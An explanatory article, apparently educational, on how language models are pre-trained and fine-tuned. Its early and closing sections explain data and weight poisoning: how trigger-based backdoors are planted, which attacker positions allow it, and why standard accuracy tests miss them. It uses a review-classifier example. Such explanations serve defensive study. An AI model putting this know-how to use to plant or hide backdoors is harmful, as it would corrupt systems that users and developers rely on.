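# Pre-training and Fine-tuning with Self-supervised Objectives, and How Poisoning and Backdoors Carry Through

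## Background: training stages, poisoning and backdoors

A language model is a program that predicts text, and developers usually build one in two stages. They first train it on a large body of general text, much of it collected from the web. Then they, or often somebody else, train it further on a smaller dataset for a particular use, such as sorting reviews or answering questions. The first stage costs so much that most organisations start from a model another organisation has trained. A person who corrupts the text or the model at that stage can therefore affect products they don't know about. Security researchers call such deliberate corruption "poisoning". The most studied result is the backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature.

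As a harmless example, suppose a shop uses a language model to sort product reviews into positive and negative. The model sorts them well, except that it labels any review containing a certain odd word as positive, however angry the rest of the review is. That word is the trigger. Customers almost never type it by accident, so the shop has no reason to notice the problem, but someone who knows the word can get a scathing review counted as positive.

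The idea of a backdoor comes from work on images. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that someone who trains an image classifier for a customer can hide a backdoor in it. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) showed that an attacker with much less access can do the same by adding about 50 images to a face-recognition training set of about 600,000.

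### Parameters, tokens, loss and gradient steps

A model consists of code and parameters, or weights, which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes as "large tables of numbers" that the code turns into output. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, but an unusual one may split into several.

Training means adjusting the parameters until the predictions are good, and for that the developer needs a measure of how bad they are. This measure is the loss. Suppose the shop's classifier gives probability $p$ to the correct label of a review. A usual choice of loss is $-\ln p$, which is about 0.1 when the model gives the right label 90 percent and about 2.3 when it gives it 10 percent. A gradient step then works out, for every parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss and how steeply,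 and moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $\nabla L$ for the list of slopes and $\eta$ for a small step size. Training repeats this over batch after batch of examples. In the notation of Gu and colleagues, the aim is to find

$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\big),$$

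the parameters for which the loss, summed over all training inputs $x_i$ and their correct answers $z_i$, is smallest. In practice training only gets near that minimum. For poisoning, the important thing about this sum is that it has no term for where an example came from. A review that a stranger planted counts for as much as an honest one.

In pre-training, the first and longest stage, the developer hides some tokens in a text, or holds back the next one, and trains the model to predict what is missing. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, defines this as self-supervised learning, because the correct answers come from the text itself and nobody has to write labels by hand. This lets developers use trillions of tokens of web text without anyone reading most of it. Pre-training produces a base model.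 Fine-tuning continues training that model with the same kind of gradient steps on a smaller dataset, which for the shop might be twenty thousand labelled reviews. Chatbot developers run several fine-tuning stages in a row and call the series post-training. Because fine-tuning starts from the base model's parameters, anything planted in the base model is present when fine-tuning begins, and experiments are needed to find out whether it is still there at the end.

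### Two ways in, and what a backdoor is

An attacker can change a model's parameters indirectly or directly. In data poisoning, the attacker places chosen examples in the training data, so that the victim's own gradient steps produce the planted behaviour. In weight poisoning, which the NIST taxonomy calls model poisoning, the attacker alters the parameters before publishing the model. Much of the literature says "Trojan" for backdoor. Both attacks differ from hiding malware in a model file, where ordinary malicious code runs when somebody loads the file. Microsoft treats that as a familiar software problem for which scanners exist. A backdoor is a conditional rule that the model has learned, spread across parameters that look like any others, and it involves no malicious code.

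The survey by Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, writes the attacker's aim as a sum with two parts:

$$\theta_P = \arg\min_{\theta}\Big[\sum_{\text{clean}} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i;\theta), y_i\big) + \sum_{\text{poisoned}} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_j \oplus \tau;\theta), y_t\big)\Big]$$

The clean part is ordinary training, in which the model learns to give each review $x_i$ its true label $y_i$. In the poisoned part, the attacker has added the trigger $\tau$ to some reviews and given them all the target label $y_t$, here "positive". The two parts hardly conflict, even though almost identical reviews can have different labels, because the trigger word appears in all the poisoned reviews and none of the clean ones, and a model with enough parameters can use it to tell them apart. Gu and colleagues compare the backdoored model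 to two networks side by side, one that does the intended task and one that detects the trigger and overrides the first network's output when the trigger is present. The attacker cannot add a second network, since the customer has specified the design, but can find weights that make the single network behave like the pair. They saw this in their classifier for handwritten digits, where some of the filters in the first layer responded specifically to the trigger.

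The trigger can be something other than a word. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists long text templates, themes and the choice of language among the triggers that researchers have used. It suggests thinking of a trigger as a conditional pattern.

Some poisoning uses no trigger. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted three backdoors in language models and, separately, a set of false beliefs, for example that one brand of printer is better than another or that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. A poisoned belief changes the model's behaviour for every user who raises the subject. In the shop, the equivalent would be a classifier that rates all reviews of one make of kettle too favourably, whether or not they contain the trigger word.

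Backdoors and poisoned beliefs differ in who they harm and how they are discovered. A backdoor requires someone to poison the training and someone to later present the trigger to the model. Vassilev and colleagues note that, among attacks on predictive systems, backdoors are the only ones in the literature that require control over both training data and test inputs. A poisoned belief requires only the poisoning, because ordinary users then encounter it on their own. It is also easier to discover, at least for a tester who thinks to ask about the subject of the belief. Some attacks have features of both. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned fine-tuning data, studies models that insert an attacker's chosen content whenever users ask for one kind of task and behave normally otherwise. This behavior has a trigger condition, like a backdoor, but innocent users meet it routinely, as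 they would a poisoned belief.

### Three attacker positions

An attacker's options depend mostly on which stage of development they can access, from the raw text to the finished product. Three kinds of access recur in the research.

An attacker who can only publish text on the web has the least control, and must hope that a developer collects it. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who can insert documents with any content, up to a fixed share of the corpus, but who does not know the model's design or how it splits text into tokens, cannot choose when in training the documents appear, and has no say in post-training. In the case of the shop's classifier, this attacker would be writing for a base model without knowing that a shop will ever use it. The approach is attractive because anyone can try it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) contrasts this with attacks on later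 stages, which require access that an arbitrary person on the web does not have.

The attacker at the other extreme trains or alters a model and publishes the weights for others to download. Gu and colleagues let their malicious trainer do anything, including adding training examples, changing the learning algorithm's settings, or writing the parameters by hand. The only limits are that the model must do well enough on the victim's own tests to be accepted, and that the attacker has no influence over it after release. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) states the second limit in its threat model: users may modify the weights or screen the model's inputs, and the publisher cannot stop them. The publisher often does not know the user's fine-tuning data either. In the example, the shop downloads a base model that already links the odd word to something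 the later classifier will label as praise.

The supplier of fine-tuning data falls between them. This might be a contractor who labels reviews, a volunteer who contributes to a public dataset, or an employee on a data-collection team, the case Chen and colleagues had in mind. The attacker in *PoisonForge* can add a small number of instruction-and-answer pairs to an otherwise honest dataset, but cannot change the base model's weights, the training algorithm or the order of the data. However, the supplier works close to the finished product and may know exactly what it is for. The contractor who labels the shop's reviews can add the trigger word to a hundred of them and mark them positive. Zhang and colleagues judge that access at this stage allows stronger attacks than access to web text, but is arguably harder to get, because companies curate fine-tuning datasets heavily and often check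 them by hand.

The positions also differ in how much of the data an attacker can poison. Anyone who supplies data to an honest developer has to avoid notice, so most studies assume that at most about 5 percent of the data is poisoned. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a malicious model builder doesn't need to hide the poisoning during training and may poison half the data, or all of it. Success against 5 percent poisoning is therefore weak evidence that a defence will work on downloaded models.

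Nearly everything known about backdoors comes from experiments in which researchers planted them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which summarises a multi-year programme of the US intelligence community's research agency, states that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". The programme's detectors found no coordinated attack in models from public repositories, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because, according to the report, some of these detectors lose much of their power on large models. Cruder poisoning has certainly happened. Vassilev and colleagues describe campaigns around 2016 in which spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter, which kept learning from new mail.

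### Measuring a backdoor, and why accuracy tests miss it

Researchers describe most experiments with three numbers. The poison rate is the fraction of the training data that is poisoned. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the model gets right. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears.

Suppose the shop fine-tunes on 20,000 reviews, of which a dishonest contractor has poisoned 100. The poison rate is 0.5 percent. The shop then tests the classifier on 1,000 fresh reviews, half of them negative. To measure the attack, somebody who knows the odd word adds it to the 500 negative reviews and counts how many come out positive. Invented but typical results might look like this:

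| Test | Honest classifier | Backdoored classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary reviews, labelled correctly | 920 (92.0%) | 918 (91.8%) |
| 500 negative reviews with the odd word added, labelled positive | 40 (8%) | 480 (96%) |

The attack success rate is 96 percent. The test uses only negative reviews because the classifier would label positive ones positive anyway, which would inflate the figure. Cheng and colleagues define this measure the same way for text classifiers but call it the label flip rate. The honest column is needed for comparison because even a clean classifier mistakes some negative reviews for positive ones.

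The shop sees only the top row. A gap of two reviews in a thousand is too small to be meaningful, because chance alone typically moves a measured accuracy of this size by nearly a percentage point. The trigger is also unlikely to appear in the test by chance. If one ordinary review in 100,000 contains the trigger word, a test set of 1,000 has about a 1 percent chance of including it, and one resulting mistake would lower the accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. A larger test set of the same kind of reviews hardly helps, because the share of reviews with the word stays the same.

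Gu and colleagues found this pattern in practice. Their backdoored digit classifiers made at most 0.17 percentage points more errors on clean images than a network trained without the backdoor. When the attack aimed at a single digit, they gave the attacker's label to more than 99.9 percent of images containing the trigger. For street signs, the detector without a backdoor averaged 90.0 percent accuracy. A detector backdoored with one sticker as the trigger averaged 89.3 percent on clean images and classified 90.3 percent of stop signs bearing the sticker as speed-limit signs. With a different sticker, the clean average fell to 87.1 percent, which a customer with a strict accuracy target might have noticed. Poisoning that aims to ruin a model altogether is much easier to catch because, as Vassilev and colleagues observe, it shows up in the standard performance figures.

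All three measures need care when they come from different studies. For a classifier, the poison rate is usually a share of examples, while for pre-training it is a share of tokens. The 0.1 percent that Zhang and colleagues mostly use would be a billion tokens in a corpus of a trillion. The rate can also mislead on its own, because Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs barely grows with the corpus. For models that write text, researchers also have to define what counts as success. In an attack meant to produce gibberish, Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as gibberish when a second language model gave its tokens a low enough probability. Someone who downloads a model and suspects a backdoor can't compute the attack success rate without first finding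 the trigger.

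## How pre-training on hidden tokens and fine-tuning on a task work

BERT, a language model that Google released in October 2018, is a convenient example of both stages because it is small and its developers published almost every setting. It is an encoder, meaning it turns text into vectors (lists of numbers) that a task-specific layer can use. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe two sizes in *BERT*, with 110 million and 340 million parameters. The smaller, BERT-base, has twelve layers and represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers.

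### Pre-training BERT

BERT's training text consisted of books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words). The model processes text as tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000. Each layer updates every token's vector using the vectors of the other tokens in the passage, so "light" gets different vectors in "a light suitcase" and "turn off the light".

Most earlier language models used only the tokens to the left of a word. Devlin and colleagues wanted each token's vector to draw on both sides, since later words often determine what a word means. This rules out training the model to predict every token in the text, because information about a token would leak into its neighbours' vectors in one layer and back into its own position in the next, so the model could copy the answer instead of predicting it from context. They therefore removed some tokens from the input and trained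 the model to restore only those.

For each passage, the training program picks 15 percent of the positions at random. At each of these positions $i$, an output layer turns the token's final vector into a score $s_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, $p_v = e^{s_v} / \sum_u e^{s_u}$. The loss is the sum of the negative log probabilities of the tokens that were really there:

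$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}} = -\sum_{i \in \mathcal{M}} \ln p_\theta(x_i \mid \tilde{x})$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of selected positions, $x_i$ the original token at position $i$, and $\tilde{x}$ the passage after the program has altered it. (BERT averages over the selected tokens rather than adding them up, which changes only the scale.)

Take the sentence "The new kettle boils water very fast", and count each word as one token. Fifteen percent of seven is about one, but hiding two shows how the sum works. The model receives "The new ____ boils water very ____". Suppose that it gives "kettle" a probability of 0.40 at the first blank, and that at the second it gives "fast" 0.25 and "slowly" 0.35. The loss is

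$$-\ln 0.40 - \ln 0.25 = 0.92 + 1.39 = 2.30.$$

This sum uses only the probabilities of the words in the original text, so "slowly" does not count, even though it makes a good sentence and the model gave it a higher probability than the original word. If further training raises the two probabilities to 0.80 and 0.50, the loss falls to 0.92. An untrained model that spread its probability evenly over the 30,000 tokens would have a loss of 20.6.

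The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is $p_v - 1$ for the token that stood in the text and $p_v$ for any other token. At the second blank, this gives −0.75 for "fast" and +0.35 for "slowly". A gradient step therefore pushes the score of "fast" up strongly and the score of "slowly" down.

The program replaces each selected token with a special mask token 80 percent of the time and with a random token 10 percent of the time, and leaves it unchanged the remaining 10 percent. Mask tokens never appear when somebody later fine-tunes or uses the model, and a model that only had to predict at mask tokens could learn to produce useful vectors only there. With the mixture, the model cannot tell which ordinary-looking tokens it will have to predict or which ones are wrong, so it has to produce an informative vector for every token. Random tokens replace only 1.5 percent of the text,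 which is too little to do obvious damage.

Devlin and colleagues tested this reasoning, and the results support it only in part. On MNLI, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, fine-tuned models scored 84.2 percent with the mixture and 84.3 percent when every selected token became a blank. Fine-tuning apparently corrects the mismatch by itself. The mixture did help when they used BERT's vectors without changing its weights, where a system for finding names of people and places scored 94.9 with the mixture and 94.0 with blanks only.

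BERT was also trained to predict whether one stretch of text really followed another or came from elsewhere in the corpus. Removing this task lowered the score by 3.5 points on a question-answering task but only 0.1 on sentiment, and RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT from 2019, dropped it. BERT's pre-training ran for a million gradient steps of up to 128,000 tokens each, or about 40 passes over the corpus, and took four days on 16 specialised chips.

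### Fine-tuning it for sentiment

Pre-training produces a model that fills in blanks. To make it sort reviews, the shop from the earlier example needs one vector for the whole review and a way to turn that vector into a label. BERT starts every input with a special classification token that doesn't represent a word, and this token's final vector, $C$, can draw on the entire text. Devlin and colleagues caution that $C$ is not a meaningful summary before fine-tuning, so the shop's fine-tuning has to make it one.

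The shop removes the layer that scored 30,000 tokens and adds a small new one, a matrix $W$ with one row of 768 numbers for each label. For two labels that is 1,536 new parameters, which start at random values. The scores are $CW^{\top}$, softmax turns them into probabilities, and the loss for a review with label $y$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} = -\ln\big[\text{softmax}(CW^{\top})\big]_y .$$

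If a review gets a score of 2.0 for positive and 0.5 for negative, the probability of positive is 0.82. The loss is 0.20 if the label is "positive" and 1.70 if it is "negative". This is the same kind of loss as in pre-training, but there are two possible answers instead of 30,000, and a person must supply the correct one. The gradient steps adjust $W$ and the weights in all twelve layers.

Devlin and colleagues used batches of 32 examples, three passes over the data and step sizes between 0.00002 and 0.00005, compared with a peak of 0.0001 in pre-training. For the shop's 20,000 reviews, three passes make 1,875 steps, against the million that produced the base model. Each of their fine-tuning runs took at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, Google's rented AI hardware. On SST-2, a collection of 67,000 labelled phrases and sentences from film reviews, BERT-base reached 93.5 percent and the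 larger model 94.9. (Developers of chatbots keep the token-predicting layer and use other fine-tuning stages, namely SFT, DPO and RL.)

### Updating all the weights, some of them, or none

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. It produces a separate copy of the model for each task, and it can destroy some of what the model learned in pre-training, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, observed this on film reviews with a next-token model older than BERT. Under ordinary full fine-tuning, the error was lowest after about one pass through the labelled examples, then rose as the model overfitted them and lost knowledge from pre-training.

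The opposite choice is to freeze the base model and train only the layers on top. Devlin and colleagues fed BERT-base's frozen vectors into a new two-layer network, which found names in text almost as well as full fine-tuning did (96.1 against 96.4). Howard and Ruder got mixed results from training only the last layer. On film reviews, the error was 6.5 percent, slightly better than the 6.9 percent of plain full fine-tuning. On sorting questions into six types, it was 16.1 percent, against 6.9 percent for full fine-tuning and 13.4 percent for a model with no pre-training. Part of the difference is probably that a two-layer network can make up for vectors that don't quite suit the task in a way that a single layer can't. Howard and Ruder's own method starts by training the last layer and unfreezes one more layer after each pass through the data, with smaller steps for the lower layers. Its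 error was 5.0 percent on the film reviews and 5.7 percent on the questions.

Many developers now use a third method, LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix $W_0$ and train a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, with $r$ much smaller than $d$ or $k$. The product $BA$ has the same shape as $W_0$ but takes far fewer numbers to specify. For example, a 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 entries, while $A$ and $B$ with $r = 8$ have 12,288 together, about 2 percent as many. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the base model, and $W_0$ stays fixed during training. Afterward, the developer can add $BA$ to $W_0$ once, so that the finished model runs as fast as the base model.

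Hu and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on RoBERTa-base. LoRA trained 0.3 million added parameters and scored 95.1 percent on SST-2 and an average of 87.2 over eight language tasks. Full fine-tuning trained 125 million parameters and scored 94.8 and 86.4. They took the full fine-tuning figures from earlier publications, so the comparison is stronger evidence that LoRA does about as well than that it does better. LoRA also reduced the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters.

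### Why a task then needs fewer labels

Howard and Ruder measured how much labelling pre-training saves by training classifiers on different numbers of labelled examples, with and without pre-training on Wikipedia text. With 100 labelled examples, the pre-trained model matched a model trained from scratch on 10 times as many examples when classifying film reviews, and 20 times as many when sorting news articles by topic. When they also continued training the model to predict words in unlabelled text from the task (50,000 reviews or 100,000 articles), it matched training from scratch on 100 times as many labelled reviews and 50 times as many labelled articles.

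A model trained from scratch has to learn from the labels alone that "dreadful" and "awful" are similar, that "not" reverses what follows it, and that the price of a kettle is a poor indicator of the reviewer's mood. A model that has learned to fill in blanks already has vectors that reflect much of this, because it needs that information to predict missing words well. The labels only have to show which of the distinctions it already makes matters to the shop.

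Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, made this idea measurable. Instead of adjusting all parameters $\theta$ freely, they allowed only changes of the form

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the base model, $P$ a fixed random projection and $z$ a short list of trainable numbers. With just 200 numbers in $z$, a RoBERTa model reached 90 percent of its full performance at recognising paraphrases. They also found that the required length of $z$ falls as pre-training goes on. If a task takes only a few hundred numbers to specify, it is less surprising that a few hundred or a few thousand examples can pin them down.

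Pre-training does not guarantee that a few labels will be enough. *Distilling BERT into Simple Neural Networks with Unlabeled Transfer Data* (2019) reports that the larger BERT, fine-tuned on 100 film reviews per class, stayed at 50 percent accuracy, which is chance. Its accuracy improved drastically when the researchers continued its pre-training on text from the task before fine-tuning. On two topic-sorting datasets, 100 labels per class were enough without this extra step. Devlin and colleagues also found the larger BERT unstable on small datasets, so they ran the fine-tuning several times and kept the best result.

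The benefit of pre-training also varies across other kinds of data. In *Transformer-Based Pulse Shape Discrimination in HPGe Detectors with Masked Autoencoder Pre-training* (2026), a study of signals from particle detectors, 65,000 labelled signals with pre-training did about as well as 260,000 without it on some of the labels. For satellite radar images, *Data-Efficient ConvNeXt Pretraining for High-Resolution Sentinel-1 GRD SAR Representation Learning* (2026) reports that a pre-trained model needed 10 to 50 percent of the labels to match training from scratch, depending on the task. The gain from pre-training usually grows as labels become scarce, but it did not for brain recordings in *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), where it averaged 0.063 with 32 labels per class and 0.070 with all of them. For text, the advantage is usually large enough that few organisations with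 a modest labelled dataset would train from scratch.

### Other ways to get answers from the data

Hiding 15 percent of the tokens is one of several ways to make a training task out of unlabelled data.

| Objective | What the model receives | What it must produce | What it becomes good at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked tokens | A text with some tokens missing | The missing tokens | Vectors for classification and search |
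| Next token | The beginning of a text | The token that follows, at every position | Writing text |
| Masked image patches | About a quarter of an image | The pixels of the rest | Vectors for image recognition |
| Image–text matching | A batch of images and captions | The correct pairing | Comparing pictures with descriptions |
| Masked diffusion | A text with anything from none to all of it missing | The missing tokens | Writing text in any order |

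For next-token prediction, the loss runs over every position instead of a selected few:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} = -\sum_{t} \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as a special case of masking, in which everything to the right of a position is hidden. In the kettle sentence, the model now predicts "new" from "The", "kettle" from "The new", and so on to the end. One text therefore provides several times as many answers to learn from, but the vector for "light" cannot reflect a "suitcase" that comes after it. Devlin and colleagues trained a left-to-right version of BERT on the same data. It was half a point worse on sentiment (92.1 against 92.6 percent), 9 points worse at recognising paraphrases and 10 points worse at locating the answer to a question in a passage.

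Images need much heavier masking than text. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, cut each image into 196 square patches, removed 75 percent of them and trained a model to restore the missing pixels. The loss is the average squared difference between predicted and real pixel values on the missing patches. They masked so much because images are redundant, they explain. A model can fill in one missing patch of sky by extending the sky around it, without recognising anything, while filling in a missing word usually takes some understanding. After pre-training, they removed the part of the model that produces pixels and fine-tuned the remaining part, the encoder, to name objects. It reached 84.9 percent accuracy, against 82.5 percent for the same design trained from scratch with a carefully tuned recipe.

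CLIP, which OpenAI described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), hides nothing. It learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. One encoder turns images into vectors and another does the same for texts. As *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) explains, a batch of $N$ pairs allows $N \times N$ possible pairings, and training makes the vectors of the $N$ real pairs similar and those of the other $N^2 - N$ dissimilar. In a batch of four, there are four real pairs and twelve wrong ones. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and text $j$, the loss for matching images to texts is

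$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ sets how sharply the differences count, and CLIP averages this with the same expression for matching texts to images. The fraction is again a softmax, with the captions in the batch taking the place of the vocabulary. A user can afterwards sort pictures into new categories without any fine-tuning, by writing a description of each category and choosing the one whose vector is most similar to the picture's.

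BERT itself is poor at writing, because it never learned to fill in a text that is mostly blank. Masked-diffusion models remove this limitation. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained a model called LLaDA by drawing a new masking share $t$ between 0 and 1 for each text and hiding each token with probability $t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diffusion}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{M}} \ln p_\theta(x_i \mid \tilde{x})\right]$$

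This is BERT's loss, except that the share $t$ of hidden tokens varies and the loss is multiplied by $1/t$ so that texts with few hidden tokens don't count for less. These changes make the loss an upper bound on the negative log probability that the model assigns to whole texts, so minimizing it trains the model to generate text. To generate an answer, the model starts with every token of the answer hidden and predicts them all at once. It keeps the predictions to which it assigns the highest probability, hides the rest again and repeats.

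The successor model in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens. Before post-training it averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks, against 63.3 for Qwen2.5 7B, a next-token model of similar size. After post-training it scored 67.1 to Qwen's 77.1. Nie and colleagues think this is largely because the Qwen model also went through reinforcement learning, but they did not match the two models' data or compute. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled the approach to 100 billion parameters. But masking may not be the best form of diffusion. In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a variant that corrupts text with random tokens instead of blanks did better on school mathematics than both masked and next-token models, at 1.7 billion parameters.

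### Masked training in 2025 and 2026

Next-token prediction underlies "virtually all production language models", according to *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026). Masked training is now used mainly for encoders, which remain common in systems that sort, search or label text but don't need to write it. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) report that users downloaded the encoder BERT-base 90 million times in March 2025 from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models.

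Developers also keep training new encoders. ModernBERT, from late 2024, can read up to 8,192 tokens at a time, compared with BERT's 512, and has become the usual template for encoders in particular languages. One of its descendants, mmBERT, covers more than 1,800 languages. The share of tokens hidden during training has risen since BERT. Weller and colleagues hid 30 percent of tokens for most of training and 15 percent at the end, and *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian* (2026) describes the same schedule. Some encoders train on a related task called replaced-token detection, in which a small model swaps some tokens for plausible alternatives and the main model must identify the replacements. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) combines this with a reconstruction task in encoders of only 31 and 61 million parameters, the larger of which handles 46 languages.

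It is unclear whether masking is still the best way to train an encoder, because developers can also convert a next-token model into one with a period of masked training. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, trained 38 models of 210 million to 1 billion parameters on the same text and fine-tuned them more than 15,000 times. Models trained with masking were generally better at classifying texts and answering questions. Models trained on next-token prediction learned faster at first, did as well or better at labelling individual words, and were less sensitive to the choice of step size in fine-tuning. For a fixed amount of computing, next-token prediction followed by masking worked best. Spending the first quarter of the steps on next-token prediction reliably gave better results than masking alone.

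Weller and colleagues reached a different conclusion about conversion. They trained pairs of models on up to 2 trillion tokens, with each pair differing only in objective and in whether a token could draw on those to its right. On MNLI, an encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2 percent and a next-token model with 400 million scored 88.2. Converting the next-token models with 50 billion tokens of masked training did not close this gap, but it nearly closed the gap in search, where the converted 400-million model scored 41.4 and the encoder scored 42.2.

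Weller and colleagues suspect that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' result reflects their small corpus of 100 billion tokens, where faster early learning matters more. The numbers fit this explanation. Both teams used about 52 billion tokens for their longest conversions, but Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' followed a first stage of 100 billion tokens instead of about 2 trillion. Masked training therefore made up a third of their total, compared with under 3 percent of Weller and colleagues'. The two teams also used slightly different forms of masking, so the question isn't settled. Later work has continued to mix the objectives. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish encoder that begins with next-token prediction and then switches to masking, and *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) recommends a period of next-token prediction even for encoders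 that started with masking. *NeoMME* (2026) lists several recent encoders that began as next-token models. A team that downloads an encoder today may therefore be building on someone else's text generator and inheriting whatever it learned.

### Whoever writes the text writes the answers

All of these objectives treat whatever the data contains as the right answer. The shop can have a second person check a sample of its contractor's labels, but pre-training has no separate labels to check. The model is given some of the words on a web page and trained to predict words that are hidden or come later, so the page's author supplies both the input and the correct answer. For CLIP, the person who puts a picture online also writes the caption that counts as correct.

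The loss has no means of marking such an answer wrong. Suppose that a share $q$ of the pages containing "The new kettle boils water very" continue with "slowly" and the rest with "fast". If the model gives "slowly" the probability $p$ and "fast" the remainder, its average loss at that point is

$$-q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p),$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. Training moves the model towards the proportions in the corpus, whatever the kettle does. Ten planted pages among a thousand honest ones would move $p$ by about one percentage point. But if the planted pages use a phrase that nobody else writes, they are the only source of answers for what comes after it, and $q$ is whatever their author wants. This is why a rare trigger suits an attacker so well. Real models share parameters between similar phrases, so neither case is quite this clean, and only experiments can tell how many pages an attack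 needs.

People cannot check the answers by hand at this scale. In the main training stage of Weller and colleagues' models, about 1.2 trillion of the 1.7 trillion tokens came from general web crawls. A person reading 300 tokens a minute nonstop would need about 7,500 years to read the web text alone. Developers filter their corpora by machine instead. Nie, Zhu and colleagues, for example, used hand-written rules and language models to remove low-quality text from LLaDA's corpus. Such filters can discard spam and garbled pages, but they are unlikely to reject a well-written page whose author chose the words for their effect on a model.

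## Why many systems depend on the same corpora and base models

The shop that sorts reviews with a fine-tuned model did not collect the pre-training text or pre-train the model itself, and few organisations in its position would. The main reason is cost, although it matters less than it did a few years ago.

### What the two stages cost

Some of the fullest public accounts of model training come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory that publishes its models together with their training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. The base model took about 47 of those days and post-training about 9.

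Single fine-tuning runs were much smaller. One run of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example answers, used 256 chips for 36 hours, or about $18,000 at the same price. One run of direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, used 64 chips for at most 18 hours, or $2,300. Reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model learns from rewards, can cost far more. Ai2 later continued one RL run for 21 days on 224 chips, or about $226,000. Most firms don't need runs this large. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes fine-tuning as feasible for most firms, and model providers sell it as a service, typically priced by the amount of data the customer uploads.

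Pre-training a small model is now cheap too. *Puro-2B* (2026) puts the cost of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B at over $1.5 million, but describes a 2-billion-parameter model that took less than $6,900 of computing. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports about $35,000 for a 6.9-billion-parameter model, including post-training. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) estimates that pre-training a 4-billion-parameter model costs $26,000 and regenerating its 500,000 fine-tuning examples costs about $100. All these figures leave out salaries and failed experiments. The best Puro model only approaches the performance of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which anyone can download for free, so even a team that could afford to train its own base model has good reason to use an existing one.

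*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) disputes this reasoning for specialised products because it ignores the cost of running the model. Pre-training a 1-billion-parameter model partly on specialist data costs more than fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter one, but the smaller model is cheaper to run. A firm that pre-trained its own model would stop inheriting another developer's weights, but it would still need a great deal of general text, which is available from only a few sources.

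### One crawl behind the open corpora

Most of that text comes from Common Crawl. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) describes it as a small non-profit with a free archive of more than 9.5 petabytes of web data, going back to 2008. Common Crawl's main crawl engineer told Baack that the archive holds a very small part of the web.

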